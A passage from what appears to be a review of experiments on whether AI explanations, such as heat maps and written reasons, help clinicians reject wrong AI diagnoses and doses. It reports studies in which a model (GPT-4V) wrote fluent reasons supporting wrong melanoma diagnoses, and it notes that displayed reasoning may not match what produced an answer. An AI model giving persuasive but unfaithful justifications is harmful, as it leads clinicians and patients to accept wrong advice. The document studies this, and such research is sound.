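Even an accurate explanation of a model's output protects a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. People who recommend explanations as a safety measure expect the doctor to notice bad reasons, distrust the recommendation and overrule it. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and showing explanations to only one group. They then count how often each group overrules the wrong recommendations. If the group that saw explanations does not overrule more of them, the explanations are not a safeguard against wrong advice, though they may have other uses.

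### What trust and average accuracy leave out

Many studies measure clinicians' trust in AI rather than whether they catch wrong advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. Trust ratings cannot show whether explanations make care safer, because higher trust helps patients when the advice is right but harms them when it is wrong.

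Average accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide what happens to wrong advice. For a yes-or-no question, a clinician who uses an AI system has an accuracy of

p × f + (1 − p) × r

Suppose an AI system gives the right recommendation for 90 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a clinician follows 80% of the right recommendations and overrules 60% of the wrong ones, so she is correct for 72 + 6 = 78 patients. With explanations, she follows 90% and overrules 40%, so she is correct for 81 + 4 = 85. Her accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but she accepts six wrong recommendations instead of four.

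Other studies compare clinicians who have AI advice with clinicians who have none. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, 76 of 87 such comparisons favoured the clinicians with AI. This is good evidence that the advice helps, but it does not separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation. The review found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

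### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

The largest direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

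The clinicians first judged two patients without AI. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the accuracy with each kind of model and, in brackets, the change from 73.0% in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
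|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions without heat maps, and by 9.1 points when they saw them with heat maps. The biased predictions therefore caused the harm, and the heat maps may have reduced it slightly. The estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be a small additional harm or a benefit that offset more than half of the loss.

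The experiment tested heat maps under favourable conditions. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained a network to recognise age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density and left the lungs uncoloured. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

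These heat maps were broadly faithful, since they showed that the network was using bone. But they could help a clinician only if she knew that a map for pneumonia should highlight the lungs, saw that this one did not, and concluded that the prediction was worthless. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent these errors.

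The participants had a median age of 34, and none were radiologists. Radiologists look at chest X-rays all day and might have reacted differently to a coloured spine. But the clinicians who act on such predictions in hospital wards are often similar to the participants.

### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report the best-known favourable result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All the radiologists saw an AI score, and a random half also saw a heat map. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and her accuracy on clear ones. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a significant gain of 4.7 points. The AI by itself scored 82.2%, which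 was better than the radiologists without heat maps.

The whole gain came from the X-rays with no lesions. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, but the figures imply that radiologists without heat maps wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of the lesion-free X-rays, compared with about 23% for radiologists with heat maps. Over 43 lesion-free X-rays, that is about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. This matters because each false alarm could send a healthy person for a CT scan.

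Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. The next table compares how the two professions handled right and wrong advice.

| | AI score alone | AI score with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed right advice | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% |
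| Factory workers overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Factory workers with heat maps followed more of the AI's right advice and overruled more of its wrong advice. Radiologists with heat maps also followed more right advice, but they overruled less wrong advice. That decrease may be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. Still, the radiologists' results don't suggest that heat maps helped them catch errors.

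Others have cited the experiment as evidence that explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow accurate predictions and more likely to overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues quote that sentence in their defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine, but only the factory workers were more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

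*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map, but the additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 participants understood and trusted one kind of explanation more than two others, but they were not experts.

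### Marks on brain scans

A trial of AI advice on head CT scans gives more support to visual explanations. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull. They reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, with no AI, with a bare prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed.

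*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports its main figures. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that rate, a clinician who would otherwise be correct 80% of the time would be correct about 88% of the time.

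That figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction as well as the annotations. Because it also covers only cases in which the AI was right, it is evidence that annotated advice helps clinicians accept a correct answer, but it does not measure how often they would reject a wrong one.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This is an important objection to judging explanations only by the errors they catch. A patient may die if a doctor dismisses a correct warning of a bleed, and an annotation showing the doctor where to look could save the patient. But which mistake does more harm depends partly on how often the AI is right. In this trial, clinicians had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate system, or for patients unlike those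 in its training data, following wrong advice could do more harm.

### Written explanations compared with heat maps

Wrong advice from language models can considerably worsen diagnoses, even those made by doctors trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 such doctors diagnosed cases with a language model's help. Those who received some flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those who received only sound ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in dermatology experiments, fluent wrong answers swayed people with clinical training much less than people without it.

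*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a written explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive, which neither of the previous results shows. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they described the size, place and certainty of a finding much as a radiologist would.

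Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants with a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written text made participants more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. These results do not show that participants caught more errors with a heat map than with the suggestion alone.

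Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation of wrong advice could still contain some, for example if it correctly described a shadow on the lung but attributed it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. Poor explanations could help participants reject wrong advice by making the mistake easier to notice, as happened in one case where the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed.

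An explanation full of errors can alert a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, but it can also make her doubt a right one. If developers improve the explanations but not the diagnoses, wrong diagnoses will come with better explanations and be harder to catch. Kayser's ratings measured whether the explanations were correct about the X-ray, not whether they were faithful to the model's reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether more faithful explanations would help.

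The participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. On average, they thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network made the predictions for both. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a heat map together than with the suggestion alone. A hospital could not rely on this benefit, because it could not tell which explanations would help without knowing which suggestions were wrong.

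The format of a written explanation may also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when given a language model's step-by-step reasoning. A list of alternative diagnoses, a format doctors know well, raised the risk that they would follow a wrong suggestion. A developer therefore could not assume that one format is safe because another was.

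### Drug doses in intensive care

Unlike diagnoses on scans, treatment decisions often have no right answer that researchers can look up. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For some patients they had no advice, for some they saw what other doctors had prescribed, and for the rest they saw an AI's recommended doses, with or without feature scores.

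The AI's advice changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without feature scores and by 85 with them. It changed the vasopressor dose by the same amount either way. The advice therefore influenced the doctors, but the explanations had no measurable additional effect. Because nobody knows the right dose for such patients, the experiment could not show whether the doctors caught errors.

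The doctors who rated the feature scores as more useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely. This is another reason to distrust studies that only ask clinicians whether an explanation helped. Nagendran and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.

The same researchers later used eye-tracking glasses in a hospital's simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive-care doctors chose doses, saw safe or unsafe AI advice on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their doses. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when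 it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations during unsafe advice and 75 during safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from the AI's recommendation when the advice was unsafe, but their fluid doses showed no such difference. They may have recognised the dangerous vasopressor doses without reading the explanations, as experienced doctors should be able to. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation with safe and unsafe advice, doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. Doctors whose original doses were unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not use unusual prescribing to identify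 which doctors most need protection.

### Wrong labels in the face of contrary evidence

Two experiments with 223 physicians suggest that doctors who use a system for months may not learn when it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute showed each physician 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered.

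The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct rating for both groups was 50.

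The physicians followed the labels, which produced misleading evidence that the labels were correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received a drug that worked. A physician who compared total recoveries would think the AI was right. She would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups to discover the mistake.

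In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The AI gave no explanation in either experiment, so the results concern reliance on AI and do not test whether explanations would have helped. The task was also artificial. Only the label distinguished one patient from another, and nobody told the physicians that the system was untested, so it was reasonable to follow the label at first. Still, the experiments show that hospitals should not leave doctors to discover a model's faults while treating patients.

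### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when right and wrong advice are counted separately. The favourable medical results come mainly from clinicians accepting more right advice, while the disappointing ones come mainly from tests with wrong advice. The same heat map can help clinicians accept right advice without helping them reject wrong advice, as seems to have happened with the radiologists in Senoner's study.

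Whether heat maps improve overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. They raised the radiologists' acceptance of right advice by 9.7 points and lowered their rejection of wrong advice by 6.9. If those effects stayed the same with a different system, heat maps would improve overall accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 42% of the time, since 6.9 ÷ (9.7 + 6.9) is 0.42. That threshold is easy to meet, so an explanation can look successful in a trial while making clinicians slightly less likely to catch the system's mistakes. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is wrong when a missed cancer does more harm than an extra scan.

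Participants may also change their behaviour when they see more errors. In Jabbour's experiment, a biased model made the predictions in half of the cases with AI. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing these cases may have reduced trust, so that heat maps helped less than in their own experiments. This could explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points to the standard model's benefit, but not why clinicians still relied on the biased predictions.

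An explanation can reveal an error only if the error leaves a visible trace. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the spine, the heat map makes the error obvious. If it mistakes fluid for pneumonia, the heat map may still be centred on the chest, as Chapagai's false alarms showed. When a model misses a lesion, there may be nothing useful for a heat map to highlight. Jabbour's experiment therefore tested the kind of error that heat maps should be best at exposing, so its result is more discouraging.

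The explanation must also refer to something the reader can check. A factory worker can look at a highlighted corner of a circuit board and see whether a part is missing, and a radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a brain scan for blood. An intensive-care doctor who reads that a patient's age and blood pressure influenced a recommended dose cannot check the dose this way, because both facts may be correct and the dose still wrong. The results fit this pattern fairly well, except for the radiologists looking for lung lesions, who could check each highlighted area against the X-ray but still did not overrule more wrong advice. Small lesions are hard to see, and a coloured patch may make an ambiguous shadow look more suspicious.

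A person can also check a marked spot without understanding the model. The factory heat maps highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, and the annotations on the brain scans marked a possible finding. Such marks might help just as much if a separate program had drawn them without using any information about how the AI reached its prediction. If so, these successes support showing clinicians where to look but are weak evidence that clinicians benefit from seeing a model's reasons.

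### What a trial in real care would need

All the medical experiments described here took place outside ordinary care, mostly on a computer screen. The clinicians could not order another test or return to the patient an hour later, and no patient suffered if they were wrong. They also saw far more wrong advice in an hour than a good system might give them in a week. In practice, clinicians might be more careful because a patient's life is at stake, or less careful because they are tired and the system has been right all month. The experiments cannot show which. They also end once the clinician chooses a diagnosis or dose, so they do not measure effects on patients.

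The trial proposed for readable models would compare a black box alone with the same black box plus an explanation. A trial in real care should add a group of clinicians who see the recommendation and a mark showing where the suspected finding is, drawn by a program trained to locate such findings. Including this group would show whether any benefit came from the explanation or just from marking the location. Researchers should randomly assign clinicians or whole departments, because a doctor who sees heat maps for some patients may apply what she learns from them to the rest.

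The trial would have to be large because it depends on cases where the system is wrong, which are rare. Suppose the system is wrong for 10% of patients and clinicians overrule half of its wrong recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group, or about 3,900 patients per group. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same clinician resemble each other.

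The researchers must also determine when the AI was wrong. A panel of experts who haven't seen the AI's advice could decide each patient's correct diagnosis from later scans and records. The panel would have to review cases where the clinician and the AI agreed, because these include every wrong recommendation that a clinician accepted, and those are the errors the trial is meant to count.

Researchers could not ethically give deliberately wrong advice about a current patient, but they could add old cases with known answers to a radiologist's usual list, give wrong advice on some of them, and reveal the correct answer as soon as she has given hers. With old cases, they could also test whether clinicians use an explanation's content or are merely reassured by having one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way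 to test this, in which researchers shuffled the feature scores to create false explanations for recommended insulin doses and showed them to doctors without saying that they were false. If doctors accept a recommendation as readily with false explanations as with real ones, the explanations are not helping them judge it.

If the trial found that an explanation only made clinicians follow correct advice more often, a hospital might still have good reason to show it. But the hospital would need another protection against wrong advice, such as a second clinician who reads the scan without seeing the AI's answer.

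## How the reader's expertise and the design of the screen change the effect

A second clinician can protect a patient from a doctor who accepts wrong advice, but someone checking a mole with a phone app has nobody to correct them and may know too little to doubt the app's reasons. Researchers have started to vary who reads an explanation and how the screen presents it, to learn which combinations help people reject wrong answers.

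### Four screens for judging a mole

The largest experiments of this kind are in dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same four kinds of screen on the public and on doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph twice, with and without an AI system that correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12. One group saw only the system's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons.

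Xu and colleagues gave the diagnostic model's answer to a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, and prompted it to explain that answer from the photograph. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V still generated reasons supporting it. In one case, an unusual but harmless mole had been misdiagnosed as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited a standard warning sign, that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

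The table shows how many percentage points each screen added to or took from people's accuracy.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The screens that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to agree with it. Written reasons did not differ significantly from the bare prediction in either column alone (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11), but the gap between the columns was significantly wider for written reasons (p = 0.03). This is fairly good evidence that written reasons make people defer more to the AI, though the size of each effect is uncertain.

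Good explanations could still mislead readers when the AI was wrong. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was highly rated, written reasons lowered accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did. Good explanations of wrong advice posed a similar danger in Kayser's experiment with chest X-rays.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

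### The accuracy at which written reasons stop helping

If an AI system is right for a share p of photographs, the average change in accuracy, compared with having no AI, is

- with written reasons: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)
- with the bare prediction: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

When the AI is right 83.3% of the time, as in the experiment, written reasons add 11.2 points and subtract 3.5, a net gain of 7.7. The bare prediction adds 7.2 and subtracts 2.4, a net gain of about 4.7. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons add 4.8 points more when the AI is right and subtract 6.5 more when it is wrong. The two screens therefore do equally well when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy, which gives p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%.

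| Accuracy of the AI | Written reasons | Bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

Written reasons therefore do worse than the bare prediction only when the AI is right less than 58% of the time. Written reasons are already worse than no AI below about 61%, and the bare prediction below about 63%. If only average accuracy mattered, this would favor written reasons in any system good enough to use.

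But some mistakes matter more than others. If the AI is as accurate as it was in the experiment, then for every 100 photographs, adding written reasons to the prediction leads to about four more correct answers when the AI is right and about one more mistake when it is wrong. It is better to show the prediction alone if the harm from an extra mistake is more than 3.7 times the benefit of an extra correct answer. A missed melanoma could easily outweigh several unnecessary visits to a doctor, but the published averages do not show how many of the extra mistakes were missed melanomas.

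The calculation also assumes that each effect stays the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. People who often see a system fail may trust it less, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm, and a weaker system may make more obvious mistakes. The break-even points are also rough because they depend on small differences between uncertain estimates.

### Doctors who resisted wrong advice

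In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The task was hard because the doctors could not examine the patients or ask them questions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases and raised the doctors' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

The ranking of the screens for doctors was almost the reverse of the ranking for the public. The bare prediction raised doctors' accuracy by 25.8 points, heat maps by 21.6, similar photographs by 21.0 and written reasons by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference between written reasons and the bare prediction was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). The experiment therefore does not establish that written reasons make doctors less accurate than the bare prediction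 does, but it gives no sign that they improve on it.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever screen they used. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while for other people it may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could have fallen by only about 11.5 percentage points, whereas the public's started near 70%.

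The doctors also failed to use much of the right advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases, compared with 79% for the AI itself. The correct disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to follow the system.

Written reasons appeared to help doctors in one way. The correlation between doctors' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. It stayed higher even when the AI was wrong. The correlation seems to have been calculated across doctors, so it suggests that more confident doctors were more accurate, but it does not show that a doctor could tell which of her own diagnoses were wrong.

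Other doctors have been less resilient. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gives more details of the trial in which flawed advice from a language model lowered 44 doctors' diagnostic scores. They had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore the model, but about 70% consulted it. Medical training and a warning about AI evidently do not protect doctors from bad advice in every task.

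### Students and specialists

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison than the one between doctors and the public. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same double effect in 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average gain was about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, that gain would disappear if the AI were right only 44% of the time.

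In a smaller trial, however, correct explanations brought no significant improvement. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial about the trial and related work, describes the test as 25 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, and students who read them were not reliably more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

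The trial had only 111 students in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The editorial also describes the comparison group as having no help from a language model. If so, the trial measured the overall harm of bad AI help, and some of that harm may have come from the wrong answer rather than the reasons given for it. The trial is still a clear warning against letting beginners learn from unchecked AI explanations, because beginners have the least knowledge to check them.

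Specialists can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's prediction and 82.7% with explanations added, a significant difference. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. In Spitzer's experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which included 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments, the radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning.

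One possible reason is that these specialists were working in their own field and could check the details of an explanation, while primary care doctors were judging rashes they rarely see. How well the reader knows the particular task may matter more than whether the reader has a medical degree.

### Why written reasons invite deference

Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it leaves the reader less to work out. Readers have to interpret a heat map and compare similar photographs, but a paragraph gives them a complete story about the diagnosis. Text can also change what people see. After reading "irregular border", someone may see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

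In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that readers see a language model as able to reason when it displays a chain of thought, because phrases such as "I initially assume" and "upon reconsidering" resemble a person thinking. Readers defer to the model when it also seems to know more than they do. The ability to reason is not enough on its own, since people know their neighbours can reason but would not let them calculate a drug dose. This would explain why lay people and students defer more than doctors, but Lack and colleagues based the argument on existing research and did not test it in an experiment.

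They conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. The concern is reasonable, particularly because the displayed reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. But experiments outside medicine suggest that a complete ban would go too far. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test.

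In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 students, adding anything to the AI's answer also had no significant benefit.

The logic questions gave a very different result. Eighty students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions.

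| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's reasons did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. The second finding is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the paper reports the same test result for both. Even these students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

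The first version of the paper claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The revised version drops this claim and concludes that the effect depends on the task. A careful reader can find the faulty step in an explanation of a logic question because everything needed to test the argument is on the page. But to judge an explanation that cites a mole's "irregular border", the reader has to know how irregular a harmless mole can be. Written reasons may therefore be safer for checking whether a patient's record meets a guideline's criteria than for reading a photograph, though the logic and mole tasks also differed in the model used and the quality of its explanations.

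### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Half gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis immediately and later reconsidered each case with it hidden.

Seeing the AI first increased the share of people whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant. It reached 19 points among doctors who read written reasons. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for making clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI. However, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

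Their measure of deference is also weak. It counts people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, even if they ignored the AI. Someone who never looks at the AI's answers and is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of being wrong on both cases the AI got wrong, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time. This may partly explain why the deferential members of the public had been less accurate without help, at 65.8% against 72.5%.

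*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a more direct measure. It counts how often a person whose first answer differs from the AI's switches to a wrong answer or refuses to switch to a right one. A hospital can collect these figures only if it records the first answer, which is another reason to ask for it.

Other evidence also favours judging first. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite research in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But people may then cling to their own mistakes. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This reluctance to switch helps only if confident people are usually right.

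A forced delay, in which the screen withholds the AI's answer for perhaps 30 seconds, requires less of a doctor than entering her own diagnosis first. She might use the time to form an opinion, but she does not have to. The delay also takes time she may not have, for example when a patient is bleeding inside the skull. A trial could separate the benefit of extra time from the benefit of committing to a diagnosis by comparing a delay with a required first diagnosis that takes equally long.

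The screen could also show reasons for more than one diagnosis. For the mole with unmatched halves, it could add the features that suggest a harmless mole. The reader would then have to weigh two arguments instead of taking one fluent paragraph as proof. The design needs care, because in Spitzer's experiment a plain ranked list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a combination of the two ideas, in which the user offers a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This could broaden a doctor's thinking, but it could also lead to needless tests.

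### Showing doubt and past mistakes

A screen could show how uncertain the AI is, but this helps only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, and students who saw these probabilities corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for students who saw written reasons. The differences between the screens fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the logic questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and showing probabilities did not improve accuracy.

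Explaining an AI's uncertainty in words may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident when the AI was more certain, but explanations of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

General warnings are weaker still. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial with medical students, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that the familiar disclaimer did not work. Asking doctors to assess how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses did not help either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, doctors who did this were no more accurate than those who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the screen did not show them their error.

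Showing people how the AI can fail may work better. Ventura and colleagues showed some of their 418 UK participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the AI's prediction. Of the introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's real performance. The match did not progressively improve as participants saw 15 cases. The study measured trust, not decisions, so it does not show whether these people would have rejected more wrong diagnoses.

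The most promising information to display is how the AI did on earlier cases like the current one. In Wang's experiment, this helped most when the AI was confident and wrong, which is when displaying its confidence fails. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found no significant benefit from charts of an AI's past performance, and people kept following the AI when it was wrong. The charts may have failed because they contained too little information about the case at hand. In the same study, people relied on the AI more appropriately after it asked them questions about the decision.

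If a hospital has too few similar past patients to give a reliable figure, the screen should say so.

### Which screen for which reader

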